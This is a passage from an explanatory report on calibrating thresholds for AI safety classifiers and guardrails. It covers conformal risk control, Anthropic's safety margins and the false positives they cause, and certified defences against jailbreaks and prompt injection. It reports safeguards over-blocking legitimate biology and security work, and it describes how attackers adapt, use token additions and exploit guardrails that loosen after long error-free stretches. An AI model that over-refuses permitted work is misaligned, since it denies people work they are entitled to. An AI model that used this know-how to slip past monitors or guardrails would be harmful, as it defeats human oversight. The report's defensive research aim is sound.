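If a miss did a million times as much harm as wrongly blocking a question, the threshold would be about one in a million, and nearly every question scoring just above it would be harmless. Sending flagged questions to another capable model instead of refusing them outright makes false positives less harmful, which lowers the threshold further. The calculation supports a wide margin in principle, but it cannot supply the actual threshold because nobody knows how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Checking whether a score of one in a million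 is accurate would also take many millions of labelled examples.

The second argument is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would, according to Anthropic, have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Starting with a strict threshold also matters because a developer can loosen it later but cannot take back a dangerous answer.

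Anthropic also argues that the margin limits the harm from partial failures, because many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, which does little harm if it lies inside the margin. The company considers Amazon's finding an example. In its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

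The developer's response fits awkwardly with this argument. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, by its own account, flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If the bypass reached only harmless material, users now face more false flags because of a fix they did not need. The developer still had a reason to make the change, because outsiders can see that a normally blocked request got through but not where the dangerous region begins, so any breach of the margin looks like a breach of the safeguard.

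The objections to the margin's width are mostly about who bears the burden. Everyone benefited from an early release, but the safeguards blocked requests from biologists, medical staff and defensive security specialists. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that safeguards stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. The company that wrote the error messages for the exam-question test treated a block in Claude Code as a hard error, and the test's write-up warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says his users want to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The margin also provides less protection when customers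 leave for a model with weaker safeguards.

### Biology in August

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Opus 5, so the update did little for professional researchers.

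According to Anthropic, the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its boundary also moved so that it blocks less. In the made-up example at the start of this section, an 86% cut in false positives was compatible with no additional misses or with seven times as many. The 85% figure for biology likewise doesn't show whether misses increased, or by how much.

Anthropic gives no miss rate for the biology classifier in either the launch announcement or the August post. In the August post, it says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%. A large increase in misses is unlikely, because a classifier that blocks all of high-school biology wrongly blocks many harmless questions, such as the one about giraffes, and retraining on a more detailed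 constitution could plausibly fix these errors without creating new misses. This conclusion is inferred from how the classifier works rather than measured.

The 85% reduction also applies to all fallbacks, including correctly blocked requests. If 5 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were correct blocks and the new classifier still caught all 5, a total of 15 fallbacks would include 10 false positives, down 89% from 95. If it caught only 2 of the 5, the total would include 13 false positives, down 86%. Users would see almost no difference between the two results, but in the second the new classifier misses 60% of the requests that the old one correctly blocked.

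### Cybersecurity in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with new cybersecurity safeguards. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as giving the figure as an average for Claude Code users, then restates it as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because interventions also include cases where the safeguard was right to step in.

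Provable and practical margins differ more than usual here because the rules also changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders do more often than attackers, but its safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, blocking a request could be correct before September and a false positive afterwards, even if the request and its risk stayed the same.

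A policy change of this kind can account for much of a reported drop in interventions. Suppose interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 50 of the original 100 were for source-code work that the new rules allow. The other 50 then fell only to 40, a reduction of 20%. Anthropic does not give this breakdown, but it reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive tasks, such as secure coding and patching known vulnerabilities. The July rules had already classed these tasks as benign, so this part of the drop is a real reduction in errors.

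The card also says that Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" because of the new model's stronger cybersecurity skills. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. A wider margin can be consistent with fewer interventions because a more accurate classifier can be set cautiously and still produce fewer false positives than the old one.

Anthropic published much more about misses in cybersecurity than it had for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every request in the company's test of known harmful cybersecurity requests, but how tightly a perfect score limits the true miss rate depends on the size of the test. If a test had 300 examples and the classifiers missed none, for instance, their true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%. Such a test also cannot show which of two classifiers is safer if both score perfectly.

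In a more informative test, Anthropic lets another model try up to 400 times to get the guarded model to complete a harmful task. The attacking model gets feedback on what the safeguards blocked, and an automatic check determines whether it succeeded. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. If Anthropic had only loosened the threshold, the attacks should have succeeded more often, so the result suggests a better classifier, although it comes from only eight runs per model.

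Outside testing adds some support. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and 10a Labs got nothing an attacker could use from more than 6,700 prompts. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan extracted useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours is short compared with the 1,736 hours testers spent on the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, where the only serious bypass took 30 hours to find.

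## Thresholds calibrated on labelled examples

Anthropic chose its first thresholds by capping false positives and accepting the resulting misses. A developer can instead cap the miss rate. Given enough harmful examples that were not used to train the classifier, a short calculation gives a refusal threshold with a proven limit on misses. The proof holds for any classifier that produces a score, and it assumes only that future harmful requests come from the same source as the examples.

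### A limit on the average miss rate

Suppose a developer scores 99 harmful requests and sets the refusal threshold at the lowest score, so the classifier blocks them all. A new harmful request gets through only if it scores lower than all 99, making it the lowest of 100. If the 100 requests are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being the lowest, so the chance that the new one gets through is at most 1%.

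This is the simplest case of a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). For a yes-or-no error such as a miss, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which:

n/(n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

n is the number of harmful examples in the calibration set, and the observed miss rate is the share of them that would get through at that threshold. Adding 1/(n + 1) counts the next, unseen request as a miss. With 99 examples and no misses, the left-hand side is exactly 1%. With 98 examples it is slightly more, even with no misses, so the only way to meet a 1% target is to block everything.

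The derived threshold is barely stricter than the one a developer would reach by tuning. On 1,000 harmful examples, a developer tuning to an observed miss rate of 1% would accept 10 misses, and the rule accepts 9. If no two scores are equal, the true average miss rate then lies between 0.9% and 1%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a way to tighten such rules further under the same assumption, but the possible improvement is small for a simple miss rate.

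The guarantee holds even if the classifier is useless. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the quality of the score determines only how useful the result is. If the scores were random noise, a threshold that missed 1% of harmful requests would also block about 99% of harmless ones.

The method requires that errors never become more common as the threshold gets stricter. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of blocked requests that are harmless does not, because the additional requests blocked by a slightly stricter threshold may be mostly harmful or mostly harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail by almost any amount for errors that don't meet the requirement.

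Some developers may already use a derived value without knowing it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score among 100 known harmful texts, and reports zero misses on the observed data. By the argument above, this threshold also limits the average miss rate on new texts from the same source to 1/101, or just under 1%.

### A limit for the calibration set in hand

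*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that this 1% is an average over both future requests and every calibration set the developer might have collected. A real developer collects only one set. Let t be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 1%. Each harmful example then has a 99% chance of scoring above t, so the chance that all 99 do is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. In that case the lowest score, which the rule uses as the threshold, is above t, and the true miss rate is above 1%. So about 37% of developers who follow the rule with 99 examples end up with a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% end up above 3%.

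This matters less to a developer who recalibrates every month with fresh examples, since the high and low rates average out over many releases. A developer who calibrates once, for a system that will run for a year, has more reason to want a guarantee about that one threshold.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee on its miss rate. The developer chooses a failure probability δ and computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate at each threshold. The developer then picks the loosest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is below the target miss rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is then within the target as long as the source of the requests stays the same.

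For yes-or-no errors, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation. If there are no misses among n examples, it reduces to:

(1 − target)ⁿ ≤ δ

With a 1% target and a δ of 5%, 299 examples are enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%. With 298, the result is 5.004%, slightly above δ. The table gives the smallest number of harmful examples that can support each target, assuming no misses. The last column, for 20 candidates, uses a correction explained below.

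| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | 95% guarantee, one threshold | 95% guarantee, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 57 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 |

The minimum number of examples for the 95% guarantee is about three times that for the average guarantee, but the relative difference in the misses they allow shrinks as the data grow. With 999 examples and a 1% target, the average guarantee allows 9 misses and the 95% guarantee allows 4. With 9,999 examples, they allow 99 and 83.

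A looser proof would have made the derived value look impractical. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound that Bates and colleagues also present purely as an illustration, a 1% target needs about 15,000 examples without a miss instead of 299. The exact calculation has almost no slack, because a classifier with a true miss rate just above 1% would pass the 299-example test about one time in twenty.

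These numbers count independent examples, and 299 rewordings of one attack give information about only that attack. Neither guarantee applies to each kind of request separately. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one is still 90% accurate overall. Similarly, a guardrail can meet a 1% miss target while missing every request that uses one technique, if that technique accounts for no more than 1% of harmful requests. Calibrating on each group separately solves this problem, but ten techniques at 299 examples each require 2,990 examples.

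### Choosing among several candidates

A developer can try hundreds of thresholds on one classifier without correcting for the number tried. The chosen threshold can be too loose only if all 299 examples score above t, which is a single event however many thresholds the developer tries. This works because thresholds on one score can be ordered from strict to loose.

Different classifiers, prompts or pairs of thresholds have no such order. Suppose 20 classifiers each have a true miss rate just above 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-example test by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer would then deploy a classifier whose miss rate is above the target.

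*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, each must pass at 0.25%, the same level as for 20 successive policy releases. For a 1% target, this raises the minimum from 299 examples to 597. The minimum grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 895 examples for 400 candidates.

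The correction is unnecessary if the developer can rank the candidates without looking at the calibration data. The developer then tests them in order, from the most promising to the least, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A wrong approval can happen only if the first bad candidate in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A poor ranking does not invalidate the result, but it may end the search before any good candidate is tested.

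Either way, the developer may then pick any approved candidate, such as the one with the fewest false positives, even if those were counted on the same data. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem in their reinforcement-learning release test by testing only one candidate.

*Learn then Test* also covers error rates that do not always fall as a threshold gets stricter, such as the share of blocked requests that are harmless. A search over pairs of thresholds, like Anthropic's, would need this more general method to provide a guarantee.

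### What happens to the other error

Limiting one error rate does not limit the other, which depends on the classifier. The experiments by Schirmer and colleagues show how far apart the two rates can be. Their monitor scores an answer for safety as a language model writes it and raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below a threshold. In calibration, a safe answer counts as an error if the alarm would have gone off at any point in it, which accounts for the greater chance of a false alarm in long answers.

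In their main experiments, they limited false alarms, using both kinds of guarantee. They tested the monitor on three collections:

- solutions to mathematics problems, where an alarm should mean a wrong answer;
- FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with a classifier trained on this kind of data to spot harmful text as it appears;
- conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, collected by Anthropic, with Meta's general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard.

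As guaranteed, false alarms stayed within the chosen limit on all three datasets. The monitor caught almost all harmful answers on FineHarm, but its detection rate for unsafe red-teaming conversations levelled off below 80%. This difference in detection came from the classifier.

Detection also fell on the mathematics problems when Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialised checking model with a signal that takes less compute, the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own words. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, detection dropped from over 90% to around 50%.

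They also compared their threshold with the e-valuator, a more complex monitor whose strictest version has a proof that false alarms stay within a set limit at every point in an answer. The proof needs the exact ratio of two probability distributions, which a trained model has to estimate in practice. The simple threshold doesn't need this ratio. With the weaker of the two answering models, the strictest version of the e-valuator exceeded the false-alarm limit when that limit was set at 5% and at 10%.

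In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues reversed the method to limit misses. This worked on the mathematics problems, but strict limits caused many false alarms. There were more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, than for a small Mistral model that solves 26%. They did not repeat this test on harmful content.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, found the same trade-off between errors in a phishing filter built on Claude Sonnet 4. Calibration cut the filter's false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised its miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. In 10,000 emails of which 2% are phishing, that would mean about 310 fewer false alarms and 13 more phishing emails let through. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a successful phishing email does, which the guarantee does not take into account.

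A developer should also check the error rate's denominator. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone, and limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. If a user sets this limit to 1% but only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a guardrail that lets everything through also meets it. A limit on the miss rate, calibrated on harmful examples alone, would rule this out.

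### Certifying a prompt when there is no score

Many guardrails are general-purpose language models prompted to answer "block" or "allow", which gives developers no score to put a threshold on. The probabilities behind the answer could serve as a score, but Anthropic's API does not return them for Claude, and OpenAI's does not return them for its reasoning models. A developer can ask the model to state a score, but Bista and colleagues got only 10 or 11 different values this way, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

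Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, certify the judge model's prompt itself. In their simpler procedure, CPS, an automatic prompt-writing tool first produces 20 candidate prompts from training data. The judge model then applies each prompt to a separate set of labelled attacks, and the exact binomial calculation, with the correction for 20 candidates, gives an upper bound on the prompt's miss rate. CPS picks the prompt that lets through the most harmless content among those whose bound is within the target, and returns none if no prompt qualifies.

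With a δ of 10%, each prompt had to pass at 0.5%. The margin this requires depends on the number of attacks. In the largest set, with 903 attacks, a prompt could miss at most 67 (7.4%) and still be certified for a 10% target. In a smaller set, with 149 attacks, it could miss at most 5 (3.4%). Even a prompt that missed none of the 149 could not have been certified for a target below about 3.5%.

If none of the 20 prompts is good enough, CPS has no others to try. The second procedure, CRISP, therefore keeps rewriting prompts in response to the results. This would ordinarily invalidate the test, because later prompts would adapt to the attacks in the certification set. CRISP limits how much information about that set reaches the search. It first estimates a bound from training data. If the certification data support that bound, CRISP returns only a pass to the search. Otherwise, it returns a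 rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four collections. Two contain prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack a model. In BIPIA, these are hidden in ordinary documents, while in Deepset, users type them directly. The third collection contains answers that may leak a confidential system prompt, and the fourth contains answers that may disclose private information. The table shows the results on BIPIA for two judge models.

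| Prompt | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless blocked | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no guarantee | 60% | 10% | 38% | 7% |
| CPS, 10% target | 6% | 16% | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP, 10% target | 2% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
| CPS, 20% target | 12% | 14% | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP, 20% target | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
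| CPS, 30% target | 25% | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| CRISP, 30% target | 20% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target on fresh test data, here and in the other three collections. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, while CPS failed in four.

The certificate that blocked the most harmless documents blocked 42% of them, close to the 44% of traffic that Anthropic's first prototype refused. A 10% guarantee does not require blocking that many, since CPS found a prompt that blocked only 16% with the same judge, data and target. The CRISP prompt missed just 2% of attacks, so it was much stricter than the target required. A threshold can be adjusted in small steps until it just meets the target, but a search over prompts is limited to the rewrites it generates. Each figure comes from a single run.

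To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues re-split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. With a δ of 10%, about five failures would have been acceptable. There were none at either the 20% or the 30% target, although one run at the 20% target certified no prompt. The average miss rate was 9% for the 20% target and 15% for the 30% target, so CRISP typically produced about half the misses allowed.

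The only target reported for the two collections of answers is 30%. On leaked system prompts, CPS blocked 22% of harmless answers and CRISP blocked 40%. On private information, both blocked 4% or less. These targets are very loose for a guardrail against serious harm. With 20 prompts and a δ of 10%, a 1% target would need at least 528 attacks with no misses. BIPIA has enough attacks for this, but no certified prompt in the table is certain to have come near that record, and the strictest ones already block many harmless documents.

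Another option is to build a score from the model's answers alone. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects several answers to the same question, measures how closely each agrees with the rest, and calibrates a threshold on that agreement with a version of conformal risk control. The method was tested on factual errors. Agreement is a less obvious signal for harm, since a jailbroken model might give much the same dangerous instructions every time.

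### Production thresholds

No AI laboratory is publicly known to set production thresholds that carry either guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models with a guarantee on its miss rate. Jawad and colleagues, who have since supplied such a guarantee, observe that developers usually write a guardrail's prompt by hand and then leave it unchanged. Companies disclose little about how they choose thresholds, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence about what they do privately.

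Their disclosures suggest that they use other methods. Sharma and colleagues used limits on false positives, and Cunningham and colleagues explain that Anthropic judges its newer classifiers mainly by how many serious bypasses testers find per thousand queries. Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but a probe can run with any threshold, certified or not. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial content filter that acts only on scores beyond an extreme percentile. This cutoff fixes the share of content the filter acts on but doesn't limit the miss rate. Methods with a proved limit remain research proposals, including *C-SafeGen* (2026), which bounds the risk of text that a guard model checks claim by claim.

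A large company probably has more trouble meeting the conditions for a guarantee than collecting enough data. Sharma and colleagues tested one system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 95% of them. If those attempts had been independent, separate from the data used to choose the thresholds, and typical of what attackers would send later, this result would have certified a miss rate below about 5.5% with 95% confidence. These conditions are hard to meet because many jailbreak attempts share a technique, and attackers change what they send once they learn what gets blocked.

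## What calibration does not cover when traffic changes or users adapt

The ranking argument behind a calibrated threshold fails if new harmful requests come from a different source than the calibration set. The new requests may all score lower than every example in the set, and the set can't be used to detect this. Collecting more examples from the old source doesn't help, because they only make the estimate for that source more precise.

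Suppose the scores of harmful requests are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 0.67 misses 1% of them. If attackers find a style of writing that lowers the mean to 2, the same threshold misses 9%, and at a mean of 1 it misses 37%. The false positive rate stays the same, so ordinary users notice no difference.

Rewriting prompts can make a classifier less accurate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on plainly worded prompts to recognise 13 categories of risk and one category of safe requests. Its accuracy was 79% on prompts of the same kind and 59% on adversarial rewrites.

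### Changes that leave no trace

A developer could watch the scores for signs of change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone labels the new data. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. Across four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, it correctly detected about 87% of the changes. Detection took about 40 inputs on average with the shorter window.

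That was an easy test, as Leong acknowledges, because the traffic changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Real attacks can be a tiny part of traffic. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and all of them start to evade the classifier, the overall distribution of scores moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to detect in a window of 100 scores. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in comment moderation, where coded abuse can increase while the text as a whole changes only modestly. Leong also set the alarm threshold empirically, without a proof, and false alarms became 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic.

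Once an alarm sounds, the developer could give more weight to the old calibration examples that most resemble the new traffic. This restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate and the same input would still get the same label. But for three of the four classifiers, the model that computed Leong's weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. It gave every old example the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the data first helped on the one kind of shift where Leong measured it.

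Attackers are harder to handle than gradual change because they search for requests that the classifier misses. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a miss rate of 1% has a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and can then resend or share it. Once they keep resending it, the miss rate on their requests is close to 100%, even though the 1% was correct when the developer measured it. Calibration cannot make the classifier harder to fool, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own monitor.

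*Performative Risk Control* (2025) treats the input distribution as dependent on the threshold, and recalibrates the threshold in stages as people respond. This suits a population that settles into a stable response to each threshold, but it suits attackers less well because they keep learning while the threshold stays fixed.

### The least a system must refuse

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how thresholds performed when the dataset changed. The tasks were question answering, classification, and extracting names and data fields from text. They did not include harm detection. The model answered only if a confidence score reached the threshold, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given.

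Even when the dataset stayed the same, heuristic thresholds missed this target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, although they abstained on about 85% of inputs. Certified thresholds never missed it, but Kotte counted only the settings where a certificate was possible. In the final tally for this target, all of those settings involved filling in data fields, a task on which the models had an average error rate of 3%.

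Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for instance moving from news articles to social media posts. The thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers, and on the other two the model answered almost nothing. These were severe tests, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new inputs. No name-extraction or question-answering setting had qualified for a certificate at 10% even on its original dataset. The results show that thresholds transfer badly to much harder data, but not how often a valid certificate would fail after a mild change.

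A short calculation shows why these transfers were so hard. Let μ be the error rate if the model answers everything, α the highest permitted error rate among the answers given, and p the share of inputs it answers. The answers given contribute at most αp to μ. The inputs it abstains on contribute at most 1 − p, which is the case where it would have got every one of them wrong. So:

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

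The left-hand side of the second inequality is the abstention rate. In Kotte's example, the largest model has an error rate of 0.24 on names in news articles and the target is 0.10, so it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs with 240 errors, abstaining on 156 leaves 84 errors in 844 answers, just under 10%. That is enough only if all 156 would have been errors. With a real confidence score, the model also abstains on some inputs it would have answered correctly, so it has to abstain more often. If the score carries no information, it has to abstain on everything.

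No calibration method can meet the target while rejecting fewer inputs than this minimum, and the minimum changes with the data. On social media posts, the same model's error rate was 0.40, which raises the minimum to 33%. A threshold that still rejected only 15.6% of inputs could not have met the target.

The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail if μ is the share of all requests that are harmful and α is the maximum harmful share permitted among the requests it lets through. If 2% of requests are harmful and the limit is 0.1%, the guardrail must block at least 1.9% of traffic. During an attack in which 30% of requests are harmful, it must block at least 29.9%. A filter that always blocks the highest-scoring 2% of requests could meet the limit on a normal day but not during the attack.

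### Thresholds that move after each error

An online method updates the threshold as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule for predictions that take the form of a range, where an error means that the true value falls outside it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the working rate from which the method computes the next range. errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 from their experiments, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and makes the next range wider. Each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions cancel one error.

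If the working rate falls below zero, the range includes every possible value and errors stop. If it rises above one, the range is empty and an error is certain. The working rate therefore can't drift far outside these limits, and adding up all the updates gives a bound for any sequence of T predictions:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With the values above and a starting rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the average is within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 predictions. This holds however the data change, even if they change in response to the method. Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it worked well, but the proof holds for any positive step size. They tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks, where the true value is known a day later, and it performed well on all of them.

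Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to decisions. A control variable λ, which makes decisions more aggressive as it grows, changes after each step by η(ε − loss), where ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. They assume that some value λ_safe is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to ε within K steps. After t steps, the average loss is then at most:

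ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

In one simulation, a robot had to cross a busy area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. When the step size η was close to zero, the robot collided with people. The theorem covers such step sizes too, but the term divided by η becomes so large that the bound is uninformative for a long time.

A robot that keeps 2.1 metres away for 99 steps and hits someone on the hundredth still meets the requirement, because its average distance is 2.08 metres. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a guarantee that holds on average over the stream as weaker than the usual one.

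The rule is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes because it loosens whenever nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer used the rule of Gibbs and Candès for a guardrail, with the same numbers, and counted each harmful request that got through as an error. After 1,800 rounds without an error, the working rate would have risen from 10% to 100%, and the guardrail would let everything through. An attacker could then get up to 223 harmful requests through in a row before the guardrail blocked everything. The overall average error would be 11%, well within the bound.

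The rule also has to know about every error. A phone app can check tomorrow's stock price, but a guardrail doesn't learn that an answer it allowed helped someone build a weapon. Skalse and colleagues designed a method for this situation. On each round, it either makes a decision, whose outcome it never sees, or asks for the correct label instead. Over T rounds it asks for about T^(2/3) labels, and with 32 possible thresholds the expected share of correct rounds is at least:

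β − 4.72/T^(1/3)

β is a setting between 0 and 1, and a round spent on asking counts as incorrect. Over 8,000 rounds, the method asks for labels on 5% of them, and the bound lies 24 percentage points below β. Even with β at its maximum of 1, it takes about 105 million rounds before the bound guarantees 99%. A "correct" decision here is a set of categories that includes the right one. On the adversarial rewrites, with 64 thresholds, this happened 72% of the time with about three categories per set, which may leave open whether to block the prompt.

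The proof also requires the whole stream of prompts to be fixed in advance. Whoever writes the prompts may know the classifier and the algorithm but can't react to individual decisions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who gets a refusal and tries again.

Other methods are designed to keep errors within the limit at every moment, not just in the long run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one on 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. It reports violations on 14 streams for a fixed threshold, four for ordinary conformal risk control and none for its own method. However, that method refused every question on nine of the 16 streams. The test also used a program to check the answers, which is rarely possible for harm. Kotte's monitor of this type also had no violations on the 16 dataset transfers, because it abstained on everything.

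Kotte proves that no method that uses only the outcomes of its own answers can guarantee staying within the limit at all times, unless it never answers. An adversary can make the first answer wrong. Kotte proposes observing the outcomes of abstentions as well, but the same adversary would defeat that too, since the first answer always comes before its outcome. More feedback helps a system learn from past errors, but if the future can be anything, feedback cannot rule out that the next decision will be catastrophic.

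### Certificates for altered prompts

Some defences avoid assumptions about where attacks come from by covering every attack of a certain form. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider attackers who add tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter fails to recognise it. Their defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the original prompt and on shortened versions with tokens deleted. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

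For additions at the end of a prompt, the procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. A filter that flags the original prompt therefore also catches it with any such addition, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The certified detection rate under attack is the same as the filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT, a smaller trained classifier, flagged all 120 it was given. Applying these rates to future harmful prompts again assumes that those prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and finding no misses in 120 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who reword or translate a request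 instead of adding to it.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table gives this number when a 20-token prompt arrives and d is 6.

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| One block anywhere | 106 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | 60,460 |

With DistilBERT on one high-end graphics processor, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds on average for a single block of up to 30 tokens. For separate tokens, it took 0.32 seconds when d was 2 and 28 seconds when d was 6. Each additional version checked can also cause a false alarm, although both filters still passed at least 97% of safe prompts when they covered additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of the prompt.

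Here d is the conservatism parameter, and lowering it does less damage than lowering a confidence multiplier. A developer who can use only a d of 2 still has an exact guarantee for additions of up to two tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also offer three faster versions without a certificate. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score, and GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete. With a 30% sample, RandEC caught over 90% of prompts with additions of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the attacker's original prompt only 30% of the time, so most of this success depends on the filter flagging prompts that still contain part of the addition. The attacks in this test targeted only the filter, and an attacker who knew about RandEC could look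 for additions that still work when partly deleted.

Most later certificates use smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The first of these, SmoothLLM, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. The resulting certificate is more realistic, but it again depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

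By 2026, certificates still covered only limited changes to a prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a model against changes to a limited number of tokens. In their tests on Llama 3, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, though this is a measured result rather than the certified figure. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general theory of this type of defence and a version that works on closed models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that provable defences, such as erasing and smoothing, are harder to build for language models than for smaller models, mainly because of the size of language models.

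## Cutoffs in training-data filters

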